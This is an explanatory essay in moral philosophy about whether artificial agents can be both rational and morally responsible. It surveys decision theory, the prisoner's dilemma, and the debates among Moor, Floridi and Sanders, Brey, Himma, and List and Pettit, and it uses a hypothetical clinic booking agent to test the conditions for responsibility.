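# Moral rational agents: whether an artificial agent can be both morally responsible and rational in its choices

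## What do "moral agent" and "rational agent" mean?

In moral philosophy, a moral agent is an entity whose actions can sensibly be called morally right or wrong. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, a rational agent is one that chooses the option with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and preferences. Most adult humans are moral agents and roughly rational ones, so the distinction rarely matters in ordinary life. It matters more for artificial agents, because engineers often build programs to maximise a score, which brings them close to the decision theorist's definition. Whether anyone can fairly blame such a program for the harm it does, or expect it to hold back from harm, is a separate question.

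### Agents, beliefs and preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean an entity, usually an individual person, that is capable of deliberation and action. Software engineers use the word more loosely, for almost any program that runs without step-by-step human control. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that several authors borrow this looser sense when they write about "artificial moral agents", and that questions of rights and responsibility then do not arise. Some disagreements about whether machines can be moral agents arise because people use "agent" in different senses.

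Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs and its preferences. Beliefs are represented as probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how confident the agent is that something is true. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an observer could in principle infer these probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads is more likely. Savage proved that when an agent's preferences among all such bets meet certain conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them.

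Preferences are comparisons between options. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down four axioms for preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
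- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two options, at the same probability, does not reverse the agent's preference between them.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose an agent will swap A for B and B for C, but likes A strictly better than C and will pay a little to swap C back for A. After three trades it has A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle until the money ran out. Each trade was acceptable to the agent, but together they leave it worse off by its own preferences.

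Continuity looks less secure. It implies that an agent will accept some small enough chance of death for the sake of ten dollars. Many people deny that they would, although they take such a chance when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

The economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to independence in 1953. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so holding both preferences violates the axiom. Yet these preferences do not seem foolish to most people.

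### Expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a way of assigning a number, a utility, to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of an act A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does A:

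EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry but carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather, so the expected utility is 5. If she leaves it at home, the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A rational agent with these beliefs and preferences takes the umbrella. She would leave it only if she thought the chance of rain was below one half.

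The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If they are changed to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The utilities represent how strong her preferences are relative to one another, as shown by the gambles she will accept. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so one agent's utility of 10 cannot be compared with another's without further assumptions.

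The four axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, but they don't settle what the agent should want. An agent that always ranks more suffering above less can satisfy all four, and so can an agent that gives away everything it owns. "Utility" here does not mean pleasure or personal advantage, although classical utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill did use the word for pleasure or happiness. A parent who would rather die than let her child die acts rationally in the decision theorist's sense when she acts on that preference. Being rational is therefore different from being selfish, although textbook examples often feature agents that are both.

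Expected utility theory remains the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, which concerns the means to given ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four problems for the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that cannot readily be compared, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and the kind of risk aversion Allais identified. Real agents also have limited time and computing power, so they can at best approximate the ideal.

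### Moral agents, moral patients and responsibility

In the simplest scheme, a moral agent is a source of moral action, and a moral patient is something that others can wrong or benefit in a way that counts morally. According to Müller, agents have responsibilities, while patients have rights because harm to them matters. An animal that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices is a patient but not an agent. Whether anything could be an agent without being a patient is more contentious.

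"Responsible" has at least three meanings. When people talk about a machine being responsible for an accident, such as a delivery robot knocking over a pedestrian, they can shift from one meaning to another within a sentence.

Something is causally responsible for a result if it produced that result. The robot's movement caused the fall, as a patch of ice might have, but that doesn't establish whether anyone was at fault.

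An agent is morally responsible for an action if it is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Ice never is, but whether a robot could be depends on what one thinks blame requires, which is the subject of most of the philosophical argument.

Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome by explaining it, making amends and preventing a repeat. Laws and contracts can place that duty on a party who did nothing blameworthy, such as the company that runs the robot. Legal liability is the form of accountability that courts enforce. People already divide such duties for ordinary machines. In Müller's car example, the maker answers for technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for the maintenance and the public authorities for the state of the roads.

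### Moor's four levels

Machines can have to do with ethics in very different degrees. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, sorts them into four levels, a scheme that the Dartmouth philosopher had first published the year before:

- Ethical impact agents have effects that matter ethically, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one. So are the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for child riders.
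- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations in their design, usually to do with safety or security. Examples are the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot of the ground and the cash machine that must pay out the right amount.
- Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and work out what to do when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, and can often justify them, but they have in addition the features that philosophers usually attribute to human agents: consciousness, free will, and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the main example.

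An explicit agent is supposed to act *from* ethical principles, while an implicit one merely acts in accordance with them, though Moor concedes that the difference can be a matter of degree. Moor thought research should focus on explicit agents because they would be sophisticated enough to be interesting but "not so sophisticated that they might never exist". The scheme is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

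Moor's levels of ethical agency have little to do with blame below the highest, full ethical agency. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 version of Moor's essay, argues that nobody needs to praise or punish a robot below that level. Such robots would have no rights, so people could hold them causally responsible and then repair or reprogram them. An explicit ethical agent could therefore be very good at moral reasoning and still not be morally responsible for anything.

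Moor proposed testing a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions and seeing whether its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. He regarded machines that could pass as futuristic. Language models now write moral justifications on request, but a system may justify one course of action well and then take another, so the test seems less decisive than it did in 2007.

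### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between rational choice and something that looks like morality. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. Police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge.

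Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". The usual payoffs, as in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
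| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so the player does not need to guess what the other will do. Comparing expected utilities gives the same result. If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates, the expected utility of defecting is 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, and that of cooperating is 3*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive whatever *p* is. The other player faces the same payoffs, so two rational agents both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

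That calculation assumes that *p* is the same whichever move the player makes. This is reasonable for strangers in separate cells, but more doubtful for two copies of one program. Evidential decision theorists let an agent treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. On their view, a player who expects the other to match its move with a probability above 5/7 does better by cooperating. Causal decision theorists, whose view the standard analysis follows, reply that the choice does not change what the other player does, and recommend defecting even then.

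The payoffs are utilities, so they already include everything the player cares about. If the numbers were only sums of money, and a player cared about the other's money as much as its own, it would value mutual cooperation at 6, one-sided defection at 5 whoever defected, and mutual defection at 2. That player would rationally cooperate whatever the other did. But unselfish players can still face the dilemma. For example, two fundraisers who each care only about a different hospital can have exactly the payoffs in the original table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes the general point that when each member of a group rationally pursues their own goals, whatever those goals are, all of them may achieve less than if they had not done so.

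"Cooperate" also doesn't simply mean "do the right thing", since the cooperators in Tucker's story are robbers keeping quiet about their crime. The game bears on ethics because many moral rules, such as those against breaking promises and cheating, require people to give up a private gain on the understanding that everyone is better off if all do. That is why philosophers such as David Gauthier think it shows something about the nature of morality.

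### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Is rationality enough to give something the status of a moral agent? A trading program might satisfy every axiom of rational choice and always maximize expected utility. Someone who denies that it is a moral agent thinks blame requires something more, perhaps an understanding of what it is doing, consciousness, or free will.

Acting morally may not always be compatible with being rational. The axioms leave preferences open, so a rational agent can have kind preferences. But some moral rules forbid an act even when breaking the rule would bring about a better outcome, and it is not clear that an agent that ranks options by the value of their outcomes can follow such a rule and still be maximising anything.

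Müller describes two views on whether a rational agent must act morally. If it must, then an agent that acts wrongly has made a mistake in reasoning. Kantian traditions in ethics have held that more rational agents better understand what is moral and are better able to act on it. The opposing view, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that rationality and morality are independent, so a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal.

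Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An engineer who builds a program with generous preferences has some evidence that rational agents can act morally, but she has not shown that a more intelligent program would become generous by itself, or that hers deserves any credit for its generosity. A philosopher who thinks that reason requires morality, and that morality requires cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, must either find a fault in the argument for defecting or show that the preferences represented by the payoffs were already irrational in some way.

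## Must a moral agent be a receiver of action as well as a source?

Some philosophers count anything that can be a source of moral action as a moral agent. Others also require it to be a possible receiver of moral action, or moral patient. Floridi and Sanders (2004) set out the options in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* and then built a much-cited case for counting machines as moral agents. They call the class of all possible sources of moral action A and the class of all possible receivers P.

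### Five ways to relate the two classes

If neither class is empty, there are five possibilities:

- A and P are the same class. Whatever can do wrong can suffer wrong, and nothing else can. Kant is the usual example. He thought that we have direct duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to a dog is wrong because of its effects on the cruel person and on other people. Floridi and Sanders call this the standard position.
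- A lies inside P, so every agent is a patient but some patients are not agents. A bear that steals food from campers deserves no blame, but a camper who tortured it for fun would wrong it. Peter Singer and Tom Regan, who both write on animal ethics, are typical holders. Floridi and Sanders call this view non-standard.
- P lies inside A, so every patient is an agent but some agents are not patients. Someone who agreed with Kant about animals, and also believed in a god that acts on the world but that nothing can affect, would hold this view. No major school of ethics defends it.
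- A and P overlap, with some members of each outside the other. A believer in the same god who thought that people can wrong bears would hold this view. It has had few defenders, though some recent work on machines comes close to it.
- A and P have no members in common. Nothing that can do wrong can suffer wrong, so murdering an adult would not wrong her. Nobody seems to believe this.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011 reprint) opens by dismissing the last option as "utterly unrealistic". It treats the two options before that as only slightly more promising, because each needs at least one "pure agent", an agent that could never be a patient. Its example is Aristotle's God, who affects the world but cannot be affected by it. It is hard to see what such a being has to do with guiding human conduct.

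A definition that requires a moral agent to be both source and receiver therefore assumes that every moral agent is also a moral patient, and a single pure agent would make it wrong. If engineers built a program that made excellent moral decisions but that nobody could wrong, the definition would exclude it before anyone had looked at what it could do. There may be good reasons to exclude the program, but they have to come from outside the definition.

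*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which examines whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake, describes a reciprocity view, on which I can have duties to you only if you can have duties to me. This view excludes bears from the moral patients, but it doesn't rule out pure agents, which are agents that aren't patients. The paper also describes a view that does rule them out, on which agency is enough to make something a patient, even without consciousness. It treats this second view as far from secure, since many philosophers think that only conscious beings can be patients.

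Personhood might also link moral agency to moral patiency. Philosophers usually suppose, as Müller notes, that an entity is a responsible agent because it is a person, and they associate personhood with free will and phenomenal consciousness (having experiences that feel like something). If so, every responsible agent is conscious and presumably a patient too. But this moves the disagreement to whether all moral agents are persons, which someone who believes in pure agents will deny.

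Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, suggest that machines could be pure agents. They imagine a program without experiences that can identify the moral considerations in many unfamiliar situations, weigh conflicting principles and act on the result. Such a program might be a limited kind of moral agent, but it would not be a patient, because on their view a patient must be able to register consciously that something has helped or frustrated its interests. A patient need not be able to feel pleasure or pain. A "philosophical Vulcan" who felt neither could still be aware that someone had ruined her plans. Formosa and colleagues present pure agency in machines as a possibility and admit that the link between consciousness and patienthood needs more defence than they give it.

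I think their example exposes a weakness in the case against pure agents.

Aristotle's God is a pure agent because nothing can affect him. Anyone can affect a program by editing or deleting it, but it is an open question whether doing so could ever wrong it. An agent that people can affect but cannot wrong would not be supernatural. Floridi and Sanders avoid the problem by defining P, the class of moral patients, broadly enough to include anything that others can act upon for good or evil, including artificial agents. On their account, machines are both moral agents and moral patients.

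### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders start from the idea that whether something is an agent depends on which of its features one observes. They call a chosen set of observable features a level of abstraction. A mechanic assessing a car records the state of the engine and bodywork, while an insurer records its market value and the cost of spare parts. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they support different conclusions about the car.

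At a given level of abstraction, something is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- Interactivity: it and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an immediate stimulus from outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

A hospital thermostat that reads the temperature and the patients' condition, and switches a heater on or off, is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive. If it could also revise its own criteria for switching, it would be an agent.

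An agent is a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. To make this plausible, Floridi and Sanders describe two carers, H and W, whom an observer watches through a video camera. H kills a hospital patient and W cures her. Both respond to her condition, change state on their own, and revise their methods as they go. One is human and the other is a machine. Floridi and Sanders argue that if the observer cannot tell which is which, she must count both as moral agents.

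That follows only if the camera records everything relevant, and someone who thinks motives matter will say it doesn't. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has guaranteed access to the intentions of another agent, human or otherwise. They think intentions become important later, when people ask whether the agent was responsible.

They do distinguish being a moral agent from being responsible. In their sense, an agent is "accountable" for any good or evil it is the source of. Lawyers and regulators use the word for something much stronger, a duty to explain and make amends. Responsibility also requires the right intentions. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so he was accountable for the evil but not responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing walker is the source of a good action, even though the search is a game to the dog.

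Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a machine. They propose that people respond to a harmful machine by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or, in the worst case, deleting it without a backup. Antivirus software already treats infected files in roughly this way.

### A spam filter at two levels

A spam filter that learns from its user shows how the account works. At the user's level of abstraction, the observables are the messages that arrive, the folders they go to, and the user's corrections. Suppose the filter sends a hospital newsletter to the junk folder. After the user moves it back a few times, the filter starts sending similar messages to the inbox. When no mail is arriving, it clears out old junk. The filter is interactive and autonomous, and it is adaptive because experience seems to have changed its rule for sorting mail. It is also a moral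 agent, since losing a message can do someone serious harm.

Now suppose that the observables include the program's code and memory. The filter stores a number for each word, reflecting how often that word has appeared in junk, and combines these numbers into a score for each message. It sends any message that scores above 0.9 to the junk folder. The user's corrections lowered the numbers for words such as "clinic", and the newsletter's score fell from 0.93 to 0.81. But the procedure was the same on Friday as on Monday. At this level the filter is not adaptive, so it is not an agent.

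Floridi and Sanders make the same point about Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it may face, containing coloured beads that represent the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played, and if it draws or wins, the operator adds more of them. Over enough games Menace stops losing. Someone who follows only the results sees it learn, while someone who can see into the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads.

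Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to say whether an agent is good or evil. A function takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and the agent is morally good as long as that number stays within an agreed tolerance. For a spam filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it puts in the wrong folder. With a tolerance of 2%, a filter that misplaces 12 messages in 1,000 is morally good, and one that misplaces 35 is evil.

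The verdict would be the same if one of those 12 messages contained a biopsy result. The designers could add a variable for each message's importance, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give it. Floridi and Sanders accept that people use their own ethical judgement to set the tolerance. The filter is "good" in that it meets a standard that others chose, and it need not represent that standard itself.

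It also seems odd that a filter could be a moral agent for its users but not for the engineer who reads its code. Floridi and Sanders reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others, and that ordinary users cannot see the code. But Lucas (2012) argues in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the one Floridi and Sanders use for moral agents is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents, so the method does not by itself favour treating machines as moral agents.

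The objection that a program is "only following its code" is weaker than it appears, because a human being may not look like an agent either at the level of individual neurons. Formosa and colleagues adopt the same three criteria but deny that current AI systems meet them, because those systems pursue objectives that their designers fixed. They think a bacterium does better, since it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. But they seem to judge the machine by its inner workings and the bacterium by its behaviour. The bacterium might also turn out to follow fixed rules if it were described by its chemistry.

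### The organic view

In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, Torrance examines what he calls the organic view. On this view, humanoid robots that run on current computing technology could be neither full moral agents nor proper objects of moral concern for their own sake, because they lack certain properties of living organisms and, in particular, are unlikely to be sentient (able to feel).

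On the organic view, a moral agent must also be a moral patient, and both require sentience. A being that feels nothing cannot be harmed in a way that matters to it. It also lacks the kind of rationality that moral agents need, which on this view depends on feeling. A care robot might predict that hot water will scald someone in its care and that she will object, but it would not understand what is bad about being scalded.

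Floridi and Sanders could agree with the organic view that every moral agent is also a patient, but they disagree with it about what makes something a patient. They count anything that others can act on for good or evil, whereas the organic view requires the ability to feel.

Moral understanding may not depend on feeling. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know that it is agony and act accordingly. Defenders of the organic view can reasonably reply that she has had other pains to extrapolate from, while a robot has had none. But this may show only that the robot would understand suffering less fully than she does. People can test whether the robot understands enough to make good decisions, but such tests would not be enough if moral agents need understanding in order to care about their decisions.

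The appeal to biology is harder to defend on its own. If sentience is what matters, a sentient machine would qualify whatever it was made of, unless only living things can be sentient. Torrance's formulation leaves open the possibility that such a machine could qualify, because it concerns robots that use current computational technologies. A later paper by Torrance (2014) focuses on how conscious experience bears on being a patient.

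### Keeping responsibility in the definition

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) defends what he calls the standard conception of a moral agent. On this conception, a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, is expected by others to meet moral standards, and is morally responsible for what it does and accountable for the consequences. The conception does not include being a receiver of action, so it differs from the "standard position" that the class of moral agents (A) and the class of moral patients (P) are the same. A pure agent, which is a source of moral action but not a receiver, could satisfy Brey's definition unless being responsible requires having something to lose.

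Brey is willing to assume that some programs will be able to deliberate about right and wrong, and he points out that people already expect technology not to produce unethical results. He thinks responsibility is the hardest condition for a machine to meet, because machines have no free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. He would call a program that met the other conditions a "quasi-moral agent".

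He objects to dropping responsibility from the definition because philosophers have traditionally tied moral agency closely to it. The concept is also useful to people, who think that those who act should answer to moral standards, be able to defend what they did, and face praise or blame for it. Brey gives a separate reason for keeping the capacity for moral deliberation in the definition. People can argue with a being that deliberates about right and wrong, whereas they can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. Language models have blurred this contrast, since people can argue with them as well.

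Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for everything else that contributes to a moral outcome. A traffic officer and a speed bump are both intentional moral factors in keeping a street safe, and a pothole that happens to slow the cars is an accidental one. The spam filter is a moral factor too. With this term, people can say that the filter did harm and needs fixing, which is much of what Floridi and Sanders wanted. To that extent, the dispute is about which word is more useful, and Brey thinks usefulness is the right test for a concept.

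Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, links moral agency to full accountability and requires a moral agent to choose freely and know right from wrong. This knowledge requires an agent to have moral concepts, grasp basic principles, recognise which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. For example, someone who knows that killing is wrong must also see that the rule covers setting fire to a person.

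Himma objects that Floridi and Sanders's criteria for moral agency are too broad. A hungry rattlesnake that kills something acts autonomously, interacts with its environment and apparently has some ability to learn. It would therefore count as a moral agent under those criteria, although nobody thinks it deserves blame.

Mabaso, who defends the idea of artificial moral agents, replies that Himma simply assumes that identifying a moral agent is the same as finding someone responsible, which Floridi and Sanders deny. He adds that the snake would not qualify as a moral agent, because it acts on instinct and cannot learn moral values, while engineers could program a machine to simulate learning them.

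Himma does assume that agency and responsibility are linked, but Floridi and Sanders assume that they are not, so the reply favors neither side. The point about moral learning does not save their theory, because adaptability as they define it need not involve values. They also explicitly allow that animals can be moral agents without free will, emotions or mental states, so they could accept that the rattlesnake is a moral agent in their sense. Someone who finds that absurd, as Mabaso seems to, needs a criterion closer to Himma's, which requires knowledge of right and wrong.

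The philosopher Deborah Johnson took a position between these views in 2006, arguing that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She did not consider them morally neutral, because people design them for purposes and use them in ways that affect others, but she refused to treat a system as detached from the people who make and use it. In earlier work with Thomas Powers, she had been willing to call artefacts "agents" for practical reasons. Even then, as Brey reports, she and Powers placed moral responsibility on the humans whose intentions had shaped the artefact, above all its designers.

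On Johnson's view, the designer's choices, the user's corrections and the filter's behaviour together caused the loss of the biopsy result, but only the people involved can be at fault. Floridi and Sanders doubt that anyone can always identify those people. Large teams write software using components whose origin may be uncertain, and programs interact in ways nobody foresaw. This is a serious practical difficulty for Johnson. But failing to find a guilty person does not show that the program is a moral agent, since some harms may be nobody's fault.

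### Can an agent with nothing at stake be responsible?

The argument from punishment tries to show that responsibility requires being a patient. To punish an agent is to do something that is bad for it. Nothing is bad for an agent that has nothing at stake, so nobody can punish it. If only agents that others could punish are responsible, then such an agent is not responsible. Himma similarly claims that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.

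Penalties can influence an agent that feels nothing, as long as it has preferences. Suppose that a referee in the prisoner's dilemma takes 3 units of utility from anyone who defects. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −2, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and any penalty above 2 would have the same effect.

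It is less clear whether the penalty is bad *for* the agent, since its utilities need not have anything to do with its own welfare. If frustrating a preference is enough to harm whoever has it, then any agent with preferences can be harmed, and the argument from punishment does not apply to it. If harm requires experience, the referee has only changed the agent's behaviour. The same disagreement divides those who think agency is enough to make something a patient from those who think a patient must be conscious.

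Courts fine companies and people blame them, although a company has no feelings of its own. Companies therefore look like a counterexample to the view that responsibility requires consciousness. Someone who holds that view can reply that a company's members supply the consciousness, since its shareholders and employees have feelings and may bear the cost of a fine.

The step from "nobody can punish it" to "it is not responsible" is also doubtful. On the consequentialist justification, one of two that Brey describes, people should praise and blame to encourage good behaviour and prevent bad. Correcting the spam filter does that, so this justification seems to make the filter a proper target of blame, which is hard to believe. Floridi and Sanders compare re-engineering a program to building higher banks along a river, which prevents floods without punishing the river. A consequentialist who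 wants to exclude the filter has to add that blame must work by getting the agent to recognise a reason.

The merit-based justification holds that wrongdoers deserve blame. If this means that they deserve to suffer, an agent that cannot suffer cannot be responsible, and the argument from punishment succeeds. But deserving blame might only mean that it is correct to judge that the agent acted badly and was at fault. People make such judgements about the dead, whom they can no longer punish. The dead once had something at stake, so this does not prove that a being that never did could be at fault. But it suggests that judging an agent to be at fault does not require the ability to make it suffer. Anyone who understands blame in this way can leave open whether an unfeeling agent could be responsible, and ask what it understood and whether it could have acted differently.

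## What must an artificial agent be able to do to count as responsible?

Companies are the best-known candidates for responsible agents that are not human beings, and the conditions philosophers have worked out for them may fit machines too. Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed three in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, sets them out before criticising them:

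- Normative significance: the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- Judgemental capacity: it understands enough, and can get enough evidence, to judge its options by moral standards.
- Relevant control: it has the control it needs to choose between those options.

One of Pettit's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very bad safety standards, but no individual was held legally responsible on a scale that matched the harm. If the company itself met the three conditions, people could fairly blame it.

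List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, later revised the conditions. He made access to information a separate condition and required that the agent be able to follow its moral judgements as well as make them. He treats the revised conditions as sufficient for responsibility and sees no conceptual reason why sophisticated future robots could not meet them. Neither version mentions consciousness. To count as an agent, List requires only states that represent the world, states that work as goals, and a capacity to act on both, and he allows that one can describe even a thermostat in those terms. The conditions on judgement and control must therefore exclude most of the things that nobody should blame.

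Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether, if companies can be responsible without being human, intelligent machines can be responsible too.

### A language model at the booking desk

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads instructions and information and picks actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. Suppose a clinic uses one to manage its appointments, and a slot comes free on Thursday. One patient has waited four months for a check on his knee. Another joined the list last week with a letter from her doctor about a fast-growing lump. The agent gives the slot to the man, and the woman waits another month.

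The choice is morally significant because the delay could kill the woman. This condition is easy to meet. The choice's significance depends on what may happen to the patients, so a much cruder program at the same desk would also meet the condition, provided that it chose at all.

Judgement is harder to assess. If the receptionist asks which patient should come first, a current language model will very probably name the woman and give sensible reasons. That may be enough under List and Pettit's original wording, but List's later version also requires the agent's judgements to guide its actions. The clinic could test this by running the decision again with the lump removed from the letter, or with a note that the man's knee is infected, and seeing whether the booking changes. It could also change things that should make no difference, such as the patients' surnames or their order on the list.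 If the agent always books whoever comes first on the list, whatever it writes about urgency, it can state a moral judgement but isn't guided by it.

The agent also needs evidence. If the clinic never gave it access to the doctor's letter, it has the same excuse a human receptionist would have. The same agent can therefore meet the condition for one booking and fail it for the next.

The agent had control in an everyday sense, because nothing outside it prevented it from booking the woman. But whether a program that samples its words from a list of probabilities really chooses anything depends on what choosing is. The program's origin raises a separate doubt. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that no robot could be responsible, because a product of engineering cannot be autonomous in the way that responsibility requires. Deborah Johnson similarly insists that computer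 systems will always be the products of human decisions, however independently they behave.

Himma requires an agent to be the direct cause of its own behaviour, and gives the example of a person made helplessly angry by a drug that someone else injected. What the victim does in his rage is not his free choice. When people train a language model, they also bring about the state from which it acts, but they don't override its judgement as the drug does, because the model has none before training. In this respect training resembles genes and upbringing, which shape people before they can object.

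The argument from engineering also seems to exclude companies, whose founders deliberately design their decision-making procedures. Someone who accepts that companies are responsible could reply that a company gets its autonomy from its members, who are free, and that a machine has no members. That reply saves the argument, but only by making human freedom what matters. Anyone who gives it must then explain why deliberate design takes freedom away when an upbringing does not.

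Piovarchy thinks List and Pettit's conditions excuse some agents who deserve blame. He imagines a company, ACME, whose constitution prevents it from considering environmental reasons or giving up profit for the environment. ACME poisons the villagers' water supply. Since it could neither judge the act properly nor avoid it, it fails the conditions on judgement and control. Yet villagers who learned this would probably still blame ACME, and might blame it precisely for being unable to consider environmental reasons. Piovarchy concludes that an agent is responsible when its action reflects its evaluations of what matters, even if it could not have evaluated things differently. He admits that not everyone shares his intuition about ACME.

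On this view, a booking agent that could not treat illness as a reason might be blameworthy for that inability. But the view applies only to agents that evaluate things. A sorting program that ranks patients by date also ignores illness, but nobody would say it considers illness unimportant. Piovarchy's view removes much of the need to show that a language model controls what it does, but someone would still have to show that it judges some things to matter and others not to.

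### The case for requiring consciousness

Many philosophers think that List and Pettit's conditions leave out phenomenal consciousness, or that the capacity for moral judgement already includes it. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) find two main arguments for requiring consciousness in the debate about machines. The first, a version of the argument from punishment, is that praising or blaming a being is pointless if it can't feel pride or shame. The second is that making moral decisions requires conscious experience.

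Himma believes that each of the capacities a moral agent needs presupposes consciousness. He says that dogs and people both act, but only people can deliberate on reasons. Philosophers interpret his view differently. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, cites him for the claim that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, while Behdadi and Munthe list him among those who think that consciousness may be necessary for responsibility but not for moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe also report that he thinks a sufficiently sophisticated and humanlike machine could be conscious. Whatever his exact view, the claim that deliberation requires consciousness needs an argument, because to deliberate is to compare the reasons for and against an option, and it is not obvious why that would require conscious experience.

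In 2021, Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms are not moral agents because they feel nothing. She called them "moral zombies", after the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences. According to Semler, who disagrees with her, Véliz argues that someone who responds to moral reasons must "feel the pull" of them. On this view, people imagine the pleasure or pain an action may cause, and this moves them to act or to hold back. An algorithm cannot be moved in this way because it has no sense of what pleasure and pain are. Véliz does not think that a moral agent must have felt every kind of pain, because some experience of pleasure and pain is enough to make sense of the rest.

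Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote in 2015 about whether autonomous machines could act for the right reasons. If one person returns a lost wallet because the owner will need it, and another returns it because a camera is recording, only the first deserves much credit. Similarly, the booking agent might put the woman with the lump first without her illness being its reason.

According to Semler, Purves and his colleagues argued that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, so nobody can program a machine to deliberate morally. They also suggested that moral judgement may need a phenomenal quality. In 2017 Jenkins, Purves and Brian Talbot made the stronger claim that robots cannot act for reasons because they lack consciousness.

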